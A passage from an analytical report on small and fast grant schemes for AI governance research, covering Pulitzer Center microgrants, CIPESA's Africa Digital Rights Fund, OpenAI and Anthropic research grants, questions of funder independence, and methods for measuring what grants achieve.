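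Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered eight. Most of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after Human Rights Myanmar sent the reports, and Facebook rejected most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The group suspects that Facebook automatically closes complaints that reach a deadline, but can't prove this.

This is original evidence on a question outsiders can't answer from Facebook's own figures, because the company publishes enforcement data only for the whole world, not by country. A legislator could use it to argue that platforms should have to publish national figures, or explain why they rejected a complaint.

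The group acknowledges most of the study's limits. The posts are not a representative sample, and some users may have deleted their own. The group judged which posts were serious enough to restrict, and Facebook might have disagreed after a proper review. Facebook's systems had already missed or allowed the 100 reported posts, so a low success rate was to be expected. One chart gives 140 deletions after the first reports where the other figures imply 135, but this error doesn't affect the conclusions.

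The group had also planned to measure how far platforms' algorithms spread hateful posts. After months of monitoring, it decided that the data were too unreliable, mainly because platforms give outside researchers so little access, and explained this in a footnote. This was the right decision, because if the funder had insisted on the original plan, it might have got a dramatic but unreliable figure.

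The effect of the $4,000 is harder to judge. Monitoring began in August 2025, when applications were still open, and continued for a year, which is longer than the grant period. The maximum grant comes to about $330 a month over that year, so the group must have had other money or unpaid help. It would probably have collected at least some of the posts without the grant, but the money may have allowed it to publish a 30-page report rather than only keep a list.

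In August, the Burmese news outlet DVB covered the findings in detail in *Meta's moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026). DVB credited the first 132 deletions to Facebook's automated systems, although the researchers had warned that they couldn't tell who had removed those posts. The article includes no response from Meta, Facebook's owner, and it is not known whether the company has changed anything.

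### Nepal, Kenya and Brazil

Open Knowledge Nepal studied a similar subject by combining figures that platforms had published with focus groups of people who make videos and other content. It produced a research report and a zine, a small magazine for general readers. According to the group's account in Pulitzer Center's *When Algorithms Decide* (2026), TikTok removed about 9.12 million Nepali videos in 2025, more than 99 per cent of them through automated detection. Meta publishes no figures for Nepal. Some creators discovered that a platform had hidden their work only when they studied their own viewing statistics, and one journalist learned by trial and error which words were unsafe to use.

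The TikTok figure doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes. The focus groups show how people experience moderation but don't measure how often it goes wrong. The group seems aware of this gap, since it wants to build a public log of moderation incidents next. It also recommended that platforms publish enforcement data by language and set up a real point of contact in Nepal.

The group also struggled to find a single decision to influence, because Nepal's government withdrew its Social Media Bill and other rules were still in draft. Seven-month grants were too short for researchers to wait for the bill to be reintroduced.

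In Kenya, the Equiano Institute ran a project on the working conditions of people who label data and review harmful material for AI companies. It planned workshops, round tables, university lessons and videos, and finally an issue brief. Its account in the Pulitzer Center's *From Invisible Labor to Worker-Led AI Accountability in Kenya* (2026) describes a workshop, a session at London Data Week and a web page of resources. At the workshop, Sonia Kgomo, an organiser at African Tech Workers Rising, said she was recruited through an advertisement for administrative work, was told only late that the job was content moderation, worked for nearly 18 months without leave, and was dismissed after organising.

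Testimony like this can be valuable to a labour ministry, but one workshop can't show how common such treatment is. The results do not include the issue brief. In September 2026, more than three months after the projects were due to finish, the institute still listed a "short policy memo" among its next steps. The institute says the $4,000 grant supported coordination, facilitation, participants' access, materials, design, a website and more, so it is unlikely to have left much for writing.

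The Brazilian project is the hardest to trace. André Ramiro, a researcher from Recife, planned to interview people in civil society and write a booklet on how to challenge algorithmic decisions, particularly about welfare payments. He wanted it to be useful to people on low incomes across Latin America, and drew on reporting about flaws in the system Peru uses to define poverty. Tech Policy Press' profile *André Ramiro* lists his Pulitzer fellowship, and the Pulitzer Center's *André Ramiro* describes his career, but neither mentions a booklet. He may still have finished it, since a booklet that community groups hand to welfare claimants could be very useful and leave little trace online.

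The training half of SOMOS Civic Lab's project has clearer results. SOMOS ran five sessions on AI and elections, attended by an average of 30 civil servants from more than ten Mexican cities and the national electoral institute. If $4,000 covered everything, the training cost about $27 per person per session. Participants practised responding to a simulated WhatsApp disinformation campaign and drafted procedures for their own cities. Mexico's 2027 elections will be the first real test of the training. The other half of the project, a workshop with Indigenous programmers in Brazil, was still being planned because SOMOS chose not to rush its partners.

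At least four of the 13 grantees had published a report or an account of their work by early September 2026. The three accounts on the centre's website all cover what went wrong and where journalism was of limited use, so the centre evidently asked about both. These accounts are more candid than the success stories most funders publish, and other funders could easily ask their grantees the same questions.

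Grantees also valued the people they met, and with grants this small, the introductions may well be worth more than the money. *South to South AI Accountability CoLab*, the Pulitzer Center's page for the wider programme, reports that more than 100 people attended its three "peer learning circles". Open Knowledge Nepal called these sessions "unexpectedly valuable", and SOMOS recruited other members of the network to teach its course.

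The centre has since moved towards larger grants. Pulitzer Center's *Grant Will Fund Teams Working Together To Examine AI's Impact on Communities* (2026) offers up to $20,000 for four to six months' work in South and Southeast Asia. Each team must include a journalist and someone from a civil society organisation or a university. Operations and staff time should normally take no more than 20 per cent of the budget. For a full grant that is $4,000, the same as the entire microgrant the year before. The projects run until March 2027, so they have no results yet.

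### Four research teams and a trip to Geneva

AI for the Global Majority is closer to a conventional research grant. The Geneva Graduate Institute, a Swiss university for international affairs, runs it with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and Microsoft, which funds it. "Global Majority" means the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions who make up most of humanity. Each team could receive 10,000 Swiss francs, roughly $12,000 at 2025 exchange rates, for eight months.

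The organisers published how they would judge proposals, which many small funders don't do. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Evaluation Criteria*, a proposal had to address at least one of four questions:

- how to give the Global Majority a stronger voice in global AI and data governance
- how to strengthen governance within those countries
- how to build knowledge and skills there
- what projects in fields such as health and farming can teach about spreading the use of AI

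Applicants needed a rigorous research design that fitted the time and money available. They also had to show how they would turn their findings into a policy brief and a presentation. Teams had to include people from different academic backgrounds, and one person claiming expertise in several fields did not meet this requirement.

The last criterion is demanding for a grant of 1,250 francs a month, which is little more than 400 each for a team of three. In practice, the members need salaries from somewhere else. The criterion makes most sense for a question like AI in hospitals, where a lawyer working alone could easily misunderstand the medicine. For a comparison of two countries' AI laws, it might add meetings without improving the research.

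The Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI for the Global Majority* names the four winners:

| Leader and employer | Subject |
|---|---|
| Jerry John Kponyo, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, Ghana | Speech recognition for people who mix languages or have impaired speech |
| Tanushree Kaushal, University of Bern, Switzerland | Risks to consumers from AI in Indian finance, and how policy should respond |
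| Jude Kong, University of Toronto, Canada | Governance and monitoring of AI in public health |
| Denise Kasparian, CONICET and the University of Buenos Aires, Argentina | AI that technology cooperatives own and govern together |

Three of the four projects are mainly about governance, a much higher share than in any of the general AI safety programmes. The Ghanaian project is mostly technical. Two of the four project leaders work in Switzerland and Canada, although their subjects concern poorer countries. Some of the money and academic credit therefore goes to universities that already have plenty of both, though this doesn't make the research worse.

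Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in what the research finds. The fourth question, on how to speed up adoption, suits the company. But Kasparian's team is studying cooperative ownership as an alternative to proprietary AI, which is not an obvious choice of subject if Microsoft wanted flattering results.

All four teams presented their work at the AI for Good Global Summit 2026 in Geneva, in a session and an exhibition organised by the ITU. That gave them access to policymakers and international organisations that a $12,000 grant would not normally provide. The institute has also published articles based on interviews with the teams about their methods and early findings. After the summit, it was still promising the research articles "in the coming months". It doesn't list the policy briefs among the results on its project page.

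The teams therefore seem to have met the presentation requirement, but their written research is still to come. Eight months may be too little time for a team to design a study, interview officials and publish. It is too early to call the scheme a failure, but nobody outside it can yet judge the quality of the findings.

### The Africa Digital Rights Fund

The Africa Digital Rights Fund has run for much longer. The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) launched it in April 2019 to support work on subjects such as privacy, internet shutdowns and access for disabled people. Ashnah Kalemera, the programme manager, reports that the tenth round brought the fund's total to $1.3 million. CIPESA received a record 430 applications for that round and made 18 awards in 14 countries. The acceptance rate was about 4 per cent, half the Pulitzer Center's. Two internal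 committees and a panel of outside experts reviewed the applications.

Only a small part of the money goes to AI. In the tenth round, Kalemera lists one project under AI governance, a plan by Women in Data Science and AI Zambia to train women in ethical AI and give them more influence over national policy. On a generous count, four others have something to do with AI:

- Research ICT Africa is studying online violence against women in South Africa, including gaps in regulation and AI ethics.
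- The House of Seshat, a new organisation in Uganda, is exploring how social media and generative AI affect political debate.
- The Zimbabwe Council for the Blind will press the government to include disabled people as it carries out its AI strategy.
- Djikke Media in Guinea will teach people to detect deepfakes, among other skills.

Of these, only the South African and Ugandan projects are mainly research. If each received the round's average award, together they got about $36,000, or 11 per cent of the money.

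Earlier grantees have produced some AI research that others can inspect. CIPESA's *Introducing “Community Fakes”, A Crowdsourcing Platform to Combat AI-Generated Deepfakes*, published with several older posts about the fund, describes two examples. In one, ALT Advisory assessed how South African organisations use AI, with input from 14 large companies and two government departments. It found gaps in the protection of people's rights when AI systems profile them. This is impressive access for a small project, since companies have little reason to discuss their AI systems with outsiders.

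The other example is Thraets, which researched AI-generated disinformation around elections in Tunisia and Ghana. It used the findings in tutorials for journalists, made a quiz on spotting fakes and built Community Fakes, a public database where people submit suspicious images and videos for others to check. The database will be useful only if people keep adding to it, which requires years of moderation that a short grant doesn't pay for.

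Grantees claim larger effects outside AI. At an online event in June 2022, a representative of the Internet Society's Namibian branch said the fund's support had helped make the country's new access to information law possible. Ayaan Khalif of Digital Shelter, a Somali group, said the grant had helped it start a conversation with the government about digital rights. An adviser at Somalia's communications ministry confirmed that the ministry had responded to the group's appeals, which makes the Somali claim more convincing than most.

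Even so, the adviser's main example was a technology strategy for 2019 to 2024. The fund opened only in April 2019, so the grants can't have much influenced the decision to write one. Both accounts also come from an event about the fund's achievements, where grantees had reason to speak well of it. The Namibian claim has the same weakness as the claim about Good Ancestors' success in Australia, since many people work on a law before it passes.

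### Why the awards grew

For its sixth round, CIPESA offered grants of $1,000 to $10,000 for projects of up to six months. Awards in the tenth round averaged almost $18,000, but the average did not rise steadily between the two rounds.

| Period or round | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to August 2021 | 45 initiatives | $564,000 | $12,500 |
| April 2019 to mid-2022 | 52 beneficiaries | $649,000 | $12,500 |
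| Round nine | 11 | $140,000 | $12,700 |
| Round ten | 18 | $320,000 | $17,800 |

Some of the early grants must have exceeded $10,000, and by 2022 CIPESA gave the maximum as $20,000. The average grant then stayed about the same until the ninth round and rose by 40 per cent in the tenth.

CIPESA has not explained the increase, but the loss of American aid is probably the main reason. The ninth round gave emergency money to CIPESA's past and present partners after the United States cut its foreign funding. According to a survey Kalemera reports in *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits*, those partners had depended on American funding for 20 to 60 per cent of their annual budgets. More than 90 per cent of the organisations were unsure whether they could keep operating beyond two months, and a third had cut staff.

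CIPESA's sixth-round call strongly encouraged applicants to share costs with other donors. A group that has just lost half its income can't easily arrange that, so each project needs a larger grant. The tenth round also included some well-established bodies, such as Amnesty International Kenya and the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission, which may have asked for larger grants. The average of $17,800 is close to the top of the microgrant range, and a few awards may exceed that range.

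Bigger awards also mean fewer grants. At the old average, $320,000 would have paid for about 25 projects instead of 18, in a year when CIPESA turned down 412 applicants. CIPESA's choice still seems reasonable, because a $5,000 research grant is of little use to an organisation that may close before the research is finished.

### Who can apply

The Global South Alliance's Datafication and Democracy Fund is a useful comparison because it has kept its grants small. "Datafication" means turning more and more of people's lives into data. We Are Tech Africa's *Global South Alliance Unveils New Grants to Study Datafication's Democratic Effects* (2025) reports that the second round had $72,000 for research and advocacy in 2026, enough for at least nine grants of up to $8,000 each.

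| Scheme | Maximum | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center microgrants, 2025 | $4,000 | Groups registered in Africa, Latin America, or South or Southeast Asia, and academics at institutions there |
| Datafication and Democracy Fund, 2026 | $8,000 | Digital rights organisations based in the Global South |
| Africa Digital Rights Fund, round six | $10,000 | Organisations and networks |
| AI for the Global Majority, 2025 | 10,000 Swiss francs | Teams from several academic disciplines |

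All four schemes are a poor fit for someone working alone. A civil servant in Lusaka who left her job to study Zambia's AI strategy would first have to find an organisation, a university post or a team. The Pulitzer Center's programme page lists "independent researchers" among the people it supports, but the 2025 call required researchers to be at an institution or think tank.

Funders have sensible reasons to prefer registered organisations, which usually have a bank account and bookkeeping, and can finish a project if the lead researcher leaves. But registration can be dangerous or impossible for a group that criticises its government. In Myanmar, many organisations closed or changed their priorities after the 2021 military coup. Funders could partly solve this problem by letting a trusted host receive the money on an individual's behalf, much as Manifund does.

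Language requirements exclude people less visibly. The Datafication and Democracy Fund accepted applications only in English, which is an obstacle for a researcher in Dakar or Maputo. The Pulitzer Center's 2026 scheme also accepts applications in Indonesian. Simple forms help too. Khalif had almost given up on donors after many rejections, and said of their English templates that "sometimes it is as if it is in another language". She found CIPESA's application easy.

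Where applicants live can matter more than the quality of their idea. For example, BlueDot can't send money to India, but a researcher in Delhi could approach the Pulitzer Center about its 2026 scheme if she partnered with a journalist. Neither that scheme nor the Africa Digital Rights Fund covers Jordan or Kazakhstan.

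## Short research grants from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft paid for AI for the Global Majority and a Swiss university ran it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have run their own short grant schemes. Their grants range from $10,000 to about $100,000, so most are larger than microgrants. But like microgrants, they pay for governance research, the companies aim to decide within weeks, and each grantee has a few months to produce something specific, such as a public report or a dataset. The funder is also one of the companies whose conduct governance researchers study, a problem that the other schemes mostly avoid.

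| Scheme | Size of each grant | Applications | Grants | Time for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | $100,000 | Nearly 1,000 | 10 | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Awards, 2025 | $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits | Unknown | 20 to 50 planned | Six months |
| OpenAI, industrial policy grants, 2026 | About $71,000 on average, plus credits | More than 400 | 14 | Six months |

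The credits pay for use of the company's own AI models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

### Ten teams and 14 weeks

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants for experiments in letting the public decide how AI models should behave. *Democratic inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023) called for processes in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and reach a decision by a transparent method. They might decide, for example, whether an AI assistant should give medical advice or offer emotional support. Anyone could apply, with or without a background in AI or social science.

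Applicants had a month to apply, and OpenAI gave itself 20 days to choose the winners. The winners then had 14 weeks to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 people and publish a report. Each grant came to at most $200 per participant, which had to cover everything, including salaries and software. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that applications came from 113 countries and that far more than ten teams were qualified. OpenAI could have given 50 teams $20,000 each for the same money, but that would have been at most $40 per participant in a 500-person trial, so the trials would have had to be much smaller.

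The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules on sensitive subjects that people of different political parties could all support. It used an AI system to draft policy clauses and added steps without AI, such as expert curation and a final vote. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans.

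The agreement on vaccines is impressive, though the wording may partly explain it. One of the most popular clauses, with 85 per cent support on average, was that the policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly" as new issues arise, which is a weak commitment. The team also found that every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, but the majority vote overruled them.

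The Inclusive.AI team studied that problem by comparing voting methods. In one method, participants spread a stock of tokens across many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. For example, three people might mildly oppose letting an assistant give medical advice and put two tokens each against it, while two people strongly favour it and put in eight each. The opponents would win a simple vote by three to two but lose by 16 to six on tokens. Participants thought a method was fairer and more democratic if it showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. This result is useful for anyone designing a consultation, but it concerns how fair the methods seemed, not whether they produce good rules.

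Another team, Generative Social Choice, developed a method for choosing a few statements that together represent the range of opinion, rather than seeking one answer everyone could agree on. The method has mathematical guarantees about representation. For example, it might guarantee that in a summary of five statements, any fifth of the participants who share a view will find it in at least one of them. A regulator could learn more from such a summary than from a single compromise, although someone would still have to make the decision.

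The Philippine news organisation Rappler held focus groups online and in person, but had trouble transcribing them because the available speech recognition tools, including OpenAI's Whisper, worked much less well in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon. Most teams also struggled to recruit people with little access to the internet, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. High support in an online trial may therefore partly reflect who took part.

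Many of the teams also found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a company might need to consult people repeatedly. But the changes may instead mean that many participants had no settled view on questions they had never considered before. Fourteen weeks is too short to find out, because a team would need to ask the same people again several months later.

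### What OpenAI did with the results

In January 2024 OpenAI announced that it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public views on how models should behave and putting them into practice. The team would also run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. OpenAI soon said it was designing this process.

OpenAI's creation of a new team is a substantial response to $1 million of grants. Few of the funders in the earlier sections could act on their grantees' findings at all. But in January 2024 the pilots were still only planned, and a company can employ people to collect public views without letting those views change a model. The strongest evidence of adoption would be a specific rule that OpenAI's models follow, with a record of which participants' answers led to it.

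OpenAI (2023) set up a shared public repository for the teams' code. As of late January 2025, nobody had changed it since 5 March 2024, seven weeks after the announcement of the new team, and ten people or groups had made their own copies to work on. The shared collection does not seem to have attracted many users, but this is weak evidence about the projects themselves, because some teams may have continued their work elsewhere.

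The open-source rule was still a good one, because a city council that wants to consult residents about AI in schools can adapt one of these tools without asking OpenAI. The teams also described their methods in a common format, with "process cards" and "run reports", so that others could combine parts of different projects. Microgrant funders could copy this at almost no cost.

### Anthropic's small awards

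Anthropic launched its Economic Futures programme on 27 June 2025, soon after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Anthropic (2025) promised "rapid grants" of up to $50,000 for empirical research on AI's economic effects, with applications accepted at any time and the first awards expected in mid-August. According to Albergotti (2025), the company's economists planned to make 20 to 50 awards. The programme would therefore have cost between $200,000 and $2.5 million, not counting credits.

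Anthropic said the money could pay for access to data, research assistants and other direct costs. It also offered help with the Anthropic Economic Index, its published data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. The awards were meant mainly for economists, data scientists and doctoral students with strong quantitative skills, so a lawyer who wanted to interview labour ministers would have been a poor fit. A doctoral student could, for example, spend $10,000 on job advertisement data to check whether openings for junior accountants had fallen.

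Recipients had six months to share their findings, so the first results were due around mid-February 2026. According to AiNews, Sarah Heck, who runs Anthropic's policy programmes, said the work did not have to be peer-reviewed. That was sensible, because economics journals often take years to publish a paper, and by then a study of 2025's AI models would be mostly out of date.

It is much harder to find out who received the money. Anthropic names no recipients in its description of the awards or in the 2026 research agenda that explains its move to larger grants, so readers can't use those pages to work out how many recipients have published. Some may well have done so, since economists usually post working papers and thank their funders in a note. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a list of recipients with links to their papers.

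Anthropic's symposium scheme, which ran alongside the awards, is better documented. Anthropic asked for policy briefs of two or three pages and paid the chosen authors' travel, accommodation and an honorarium to present them in Washington or London. Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals* lists speakers and other awardees from the Washington event, and says many of their proposals informed nine categories of policy ideas that the company published. The ideas included a plan by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, for workforce training grants, and a proposal to give citizens a stake in AI revenues through sovereign wealth funds.

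A brief and a plane ticket cost far less than a $50,000 study, and the public can see the results. But the two schemes had different purposes. A short brief mostly sets out its author's existing views, while the research awards were meant to produce new evidence, which takes longer and can fail.

### From $50,000 to $5 million

Anthropic extended the research grants to Britain and the European Union around the time of its London symposium in November 2025. It changed direction on 10 June 2026, when it announced a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund. It explained the change in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

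The Fund will mainly support projects of $5 million to $30 million and will not directly pay for projects below $1 million. That minimum is 20 times the maximum under the old awards. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits may apply. Individuals can lead a project only through their institution. At $5 million to $30 million each, $200 million would pay for seven to 40 projects, so Anthropic may make about as many grants as it planned in 2025, for at least 80 times the money.

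This is partly because Anthropic now wants different research. The 2025 awards were for measuring AI's effects on the economy, whereas the Fund is for testing how governments and employers could respond. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands its training programmes to see whether they could handle a wave of redundancies. Experiments like this are expensive. Giving 100 people $1,000 a month for a year costs $1.2 million before analysis, and a trial that small would probably not be convincing.

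Anthropic's other reason is more relevant to microgrants. It wrote that the earlier programme had shown it was "hard for us to scale capacity to manage many small grants at once". Anthropic was describing an administrative problem, and did not say the research was poor. BlueDot makes around 40 grants a week, but it asks little of its grantees and gives them little help. Anthropic offered credits and advice on its data, and an economist had to judge each award. Staff time per grant probably limited the programme more than money did.

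If so, a large company may be the wrong organisation to run small grants directly. Anthropic seems to partly accept this, since it is interested in partners that could run a programme of small pilots. A partner with $1 million could make 50 grants of $20,000. Until one does, a doctoral student who would have asked for $10,000 in 2025 has nowhere to apply within the programme, because the old awards are closed to applications and Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page now presents only the large Fund.

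Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a separate fund that would hold 5 per cent of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and more as the company grows. It named AI's effect on jobs as one area where "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million, and mentioned large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people.

### Fourteen institutions

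OpenAI returned to short grants in 2026. In April it published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on how to share the gains from AI and prepare for its risks, and then invited others to work on its ideas. Applications closed on 28 June. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winners from more than 400 applicants, an acceptance rate of at most 3.5 per cent. The winners share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. Their projects last six months, with results due in 2027.

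All 14 grants went to organisations. Ten are think tanks or other policy groups, including the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. The other four are a mathematics institute and a university hospital in Brazil, and universities in Singapore and South Korea.

In a project this short, established institutions have the advantage of researchers who can start immediately and legislators who already read their reports. But the grant is likely to make less difference to them. Windfall Trust, for example, will expand an existing network of working groups in five countries and regions and add an international one. If it received the average grant of $71,000, each of the six groups would get about $12,000. That may pay for some extra meetings and reports, but other funders must be covering much of the cost. An independent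 researcher could work full-time for two or three months on the same $12,000.

Several of the promised outputs will be easy to check:

- The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without control, and design a common way for AI companies to classify such incidents.
- The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether countries can legally share information about the biological risks of AI.
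- Yonsei University will publish a pilot dataset and codebook on how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government.

Only the first two of these and a training project for national security professionals deal directly with the dangers of advanced AI. Seven of the 14 projects are about economic or energy policy. The other four, including Yonsei's, are mostly about ways of using AI, and the one on organising patients' records in Brazilian hospitals is barely governance research.

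The credits may partly explain this. They could be worth as much as the cash, but only to a team that needs to run OpenAI's models. Yonsei can use them to analyse thousands of pages of parliamentary records, whereas a lawyer comparing rules on information-sharing may hardly need them. A governance researcher comparing offers therefore has reason to give more weight to the cash. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value.

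### Who sets the questions

A company can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, even if it never alters the findings. The four schemes gave researchers different amounts of freedom.

| Scheme | Questions | Who selects | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI's list of eight, or the team's own | OpenAI staff and outside experts | Public report and open-source code required |
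| Research Awards, 2025 | Anthropic's list, or the applicant's own | Anthropic's economists | Recipients asked to share findings within six months |
| Industrial policy grants, 2026 | A proposal in OpenAI's policy paper | OpenAI | Outputs set out in each project's plan |
| Research Fund, 2026 | Five priorities, with other ideas welcome | Anthropic | Partners asked to share findings at milestones |

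OpenAI's eight questions in 2023 were all about how a model should behave, such as how it should depict "a CEO" or "a nurse". This focus was practical because OpenAI could change a model's behaviour to match the public's answer and test the result. OpenAI also wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, but none of the questions was about whether or when to deploy one. A team could have proposed that question itself, but doing so would have been risky when applying for a $100,000 grant.

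The 2026 grants were more restrictive. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required applicants to identify the specific OpenAI proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Critics could therefore seek funding to show that one of OpenAI's ideas would not work, but anyone whose main concern was missing from OpenAI's proposals would have had to present it as a comment on one of them. None of the 14 summaries mentions making AI companies legally liable for harm or requiring them to get a licence before releasing a model.

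Anthropic has given researchers a wider choice of questions. Its 2025 list included some that suit a company selling AI, such as how to speed up adoption by small businesses, but also questions about lost jobs and strained public finances, and applicants could suggest others. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported that the new Fund would evaluate policies the company "deems promising". Those policies include taxes on corporate profits and on computing power, which Anthropic would presumably have to pay. Their inclusion suggests that the company wanted more than convenient research.

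### Publishing and criticising

The 2023 scheme had the strongest publication rule. Every team had to publish a report by a fixed date and release its code under an open licence, so OpenAI could not easily suppress a result it disliked. Anthropic only asks recipients to share their findings, though economists already have good reason to publish strong papers.

A researcher critical of the company would also want to know whether it can read a draft and ask for changes, and what happens to the remaining money if they disagree. Neither company addressed this in its public calls. In its 2023 call, OpenAI left the detailed conditions to separate grant terms. Both companies could reassure applicants by publishing their standard agreement, with a clause that lets them request changes only to correct factual errors or protect confidential data.

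A contract cannot stop researchers from worrying about their next grant. A researcher who publishes something that embarrasses the company might lose future money, credits, help with data and invitations to events, and so may soften a conclusion even if nobody at the company has hinted at a threat. The risk grows with the size of the grant, so on this point the old awards were better than the Fund that followed them. An economist with a university salary and a $30,000 award can risk annoying Anthropic much more easily than a 20-person institute working on a $10 million pilot.

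Taking money from several companies only partly protects a think tank's independence. Microsoft, for example, lists CEPS's chief data scientist, Pierre-Alexandre Balland, as a fellow of its AI Economy Institute, and CEPS is now also an OpenAI grantee. Balland may have no role in the OpenAI project. A think tank with two such funders can more easily risk offending one of them, but it might still hesitate to recommend a rule that both would dislike.

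The companies have mostly answered such concerns by stressing political balance and openness to disagreement. Heck told Albergotti that she wanted Anthropic to be "politically agnostic" as far as possible, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Program Probes ‘Good and Bad’ of AI Disruption* quotes her saying that research should not have "predetermined outcomes". OpenAI invited its 2026 grantees to challenge assumptions, "including ours". Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American winners come from across the political spectrum. One project brings together the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute.

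This is a good safeguard against party bias, but it does little about dependence on OpenAI, since conservative and liberal think tanks may both hope for another grant. Outside selectors would help more. In 2023 OpenAI chose the teams together with outside experts in democratic governance, but it did not mention outside selectors when it announced the 2026 winners.

### Does company money change the findings?

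Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Albergotti reports accusations that Anthropic uses AI safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its value. On that view, even honest research can help a funder promote its products if it finds that AI is transforming the economy.

A related criticism is "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people to look democratic but keeps all the power. OpenAI itself named this as a danger in 2023, and said that the results of the experiments would not bind it. Two of the teams found that taking part in a session made people more confident that the public could help guide AI. That is encouraging if OpenAI acts on what participants say, but otherwise the sessions will have made them more confident without giving them any more influence.

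It is not obvious which findings the companies would prefer, so an economist who wanted to please a funder would not always know how. Amodei has warned of mass job losses, and a grantee who found none would contradict him. But such a finding might reassure customers and politicians who are nervous about AI. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in 2025 that the company had seen no evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

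Of these schemes, Democratic Inputs offers the most findings to examine, and OpenAI published some that were unflattering. It reported the Rappler team's trouble with speech recognition, including OpenAI's own Whisper, and the finding that online recruits were too optimistic about AI. It also reported that participants in two projects were wary of giving AI systems and their developers much power over democratic institutions. But these criticisms were fairly mild, and most of them supported the case for more work of the same kind. They are not evidence of what would have happened if a team had concluded that OpenAI should delay a model.

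The 2026 grants could provide a better test. Each applicant had to say which OpenAI proposal the project would develop, evaluate or challenge. If OpenAI published those statements, outsiders could compare them with the 2027 reports and count how many grantees rejected the idea they had examined. A low number would not prove that the money had influenced anyone, because people who liked the proposals were probably more likely to apply, and OpenAI may have preferred them. But OpenAI turned down nearly 400 applicants, and some of them will do their projects with other money. If they reach noticeably harsher conclusions about the same proposals, OpenAI's grantees would need to explain the difference.

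## What studies of small and fast grants in science have found

Comparing OpenAI's grantees with the applicants it turned down would help show what difference its grants made. Researchers have made such comparisons in science funding for years, though mostly among salaried scientists with much larger grants. Others have evaluated small and fast schemes without any comparison, so their results, like the success stories that AI funders publish, are hard to interpret.

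Counting the good papers that grantees write does not show how many the grants produced, because funders try to choose people who will do well, and many of those people would do well anyway. Suppose 200 people apply for a $5,000 grant, and 60 of them would write a good paper without it. A funder with excellent judgement picks 20 of the 60 and can later list 20 good papers, although its money produced none of them. Another funder picks 20 people who could not have written a paper without the grant, and six of them write one. The second funder has fewer papers to list, but its grants produced six more than the first funder's did.

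Comparing the first funder's grantees with everyone it rejected would be even more misleading. All 20 grantees wrote a good paper, against 40 of the 180 rejected applicants (22 per cent), so the grant would look very effective even if it had done nothing. A fair test would compare the grantees with people who were equally promising but did not get the money.

### Close calls and lotteries

One way to estimate a grant's effect is to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, scored its applications and for a time funded those that averaged more than 2.5. An applicant with 2.4 was probably about as good as one with 2.6, so if those with 2.6 later did much better, the grant would be the most likely explanation. The method works only if the funder keeps its scores, follows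 up the people it rejected and applies the threshold strictly, since a manager who raises a favoured applicant's score from 2.4 to 2.6 biases the comparison.

This method measures a grant's effect on borderline applicants. A funder that practises hits-based giving hopes for a few huge successes, and the people who achieve them may have scored 4. Such a funder could find no effect among borderline applicants and still be right about its programme as a whole.

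A partial lottery chooses grantees at random from all the applicants reviewers place above a set bar. Winners and losers should therefore be alike on average, even in things reviewers can't score, such as savings or determination, and any later difference between the two groups is the average effect of the grant. But the funder needs many applicants, because in a small group the winners can include more of the best people by chance. The average can also easily be barely affected by the one grantee in a hundred whose work changes a law.

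*The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, by Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, followed the teams behind 1,263 proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund, a public research fund, and compared those that were funded with those that were not. All the proposals had reached the second round of selection between 2003 and 2008. The study adjusted for quality using reviewers' evaluations and each team's earlier record, a less strict method than comparing teams just above and below the funding cutoff. According to Te Pūnaha Matatini, a research centre where Jaffe was an investigator, the funded researchers went on to publish more papers and receive more citations.

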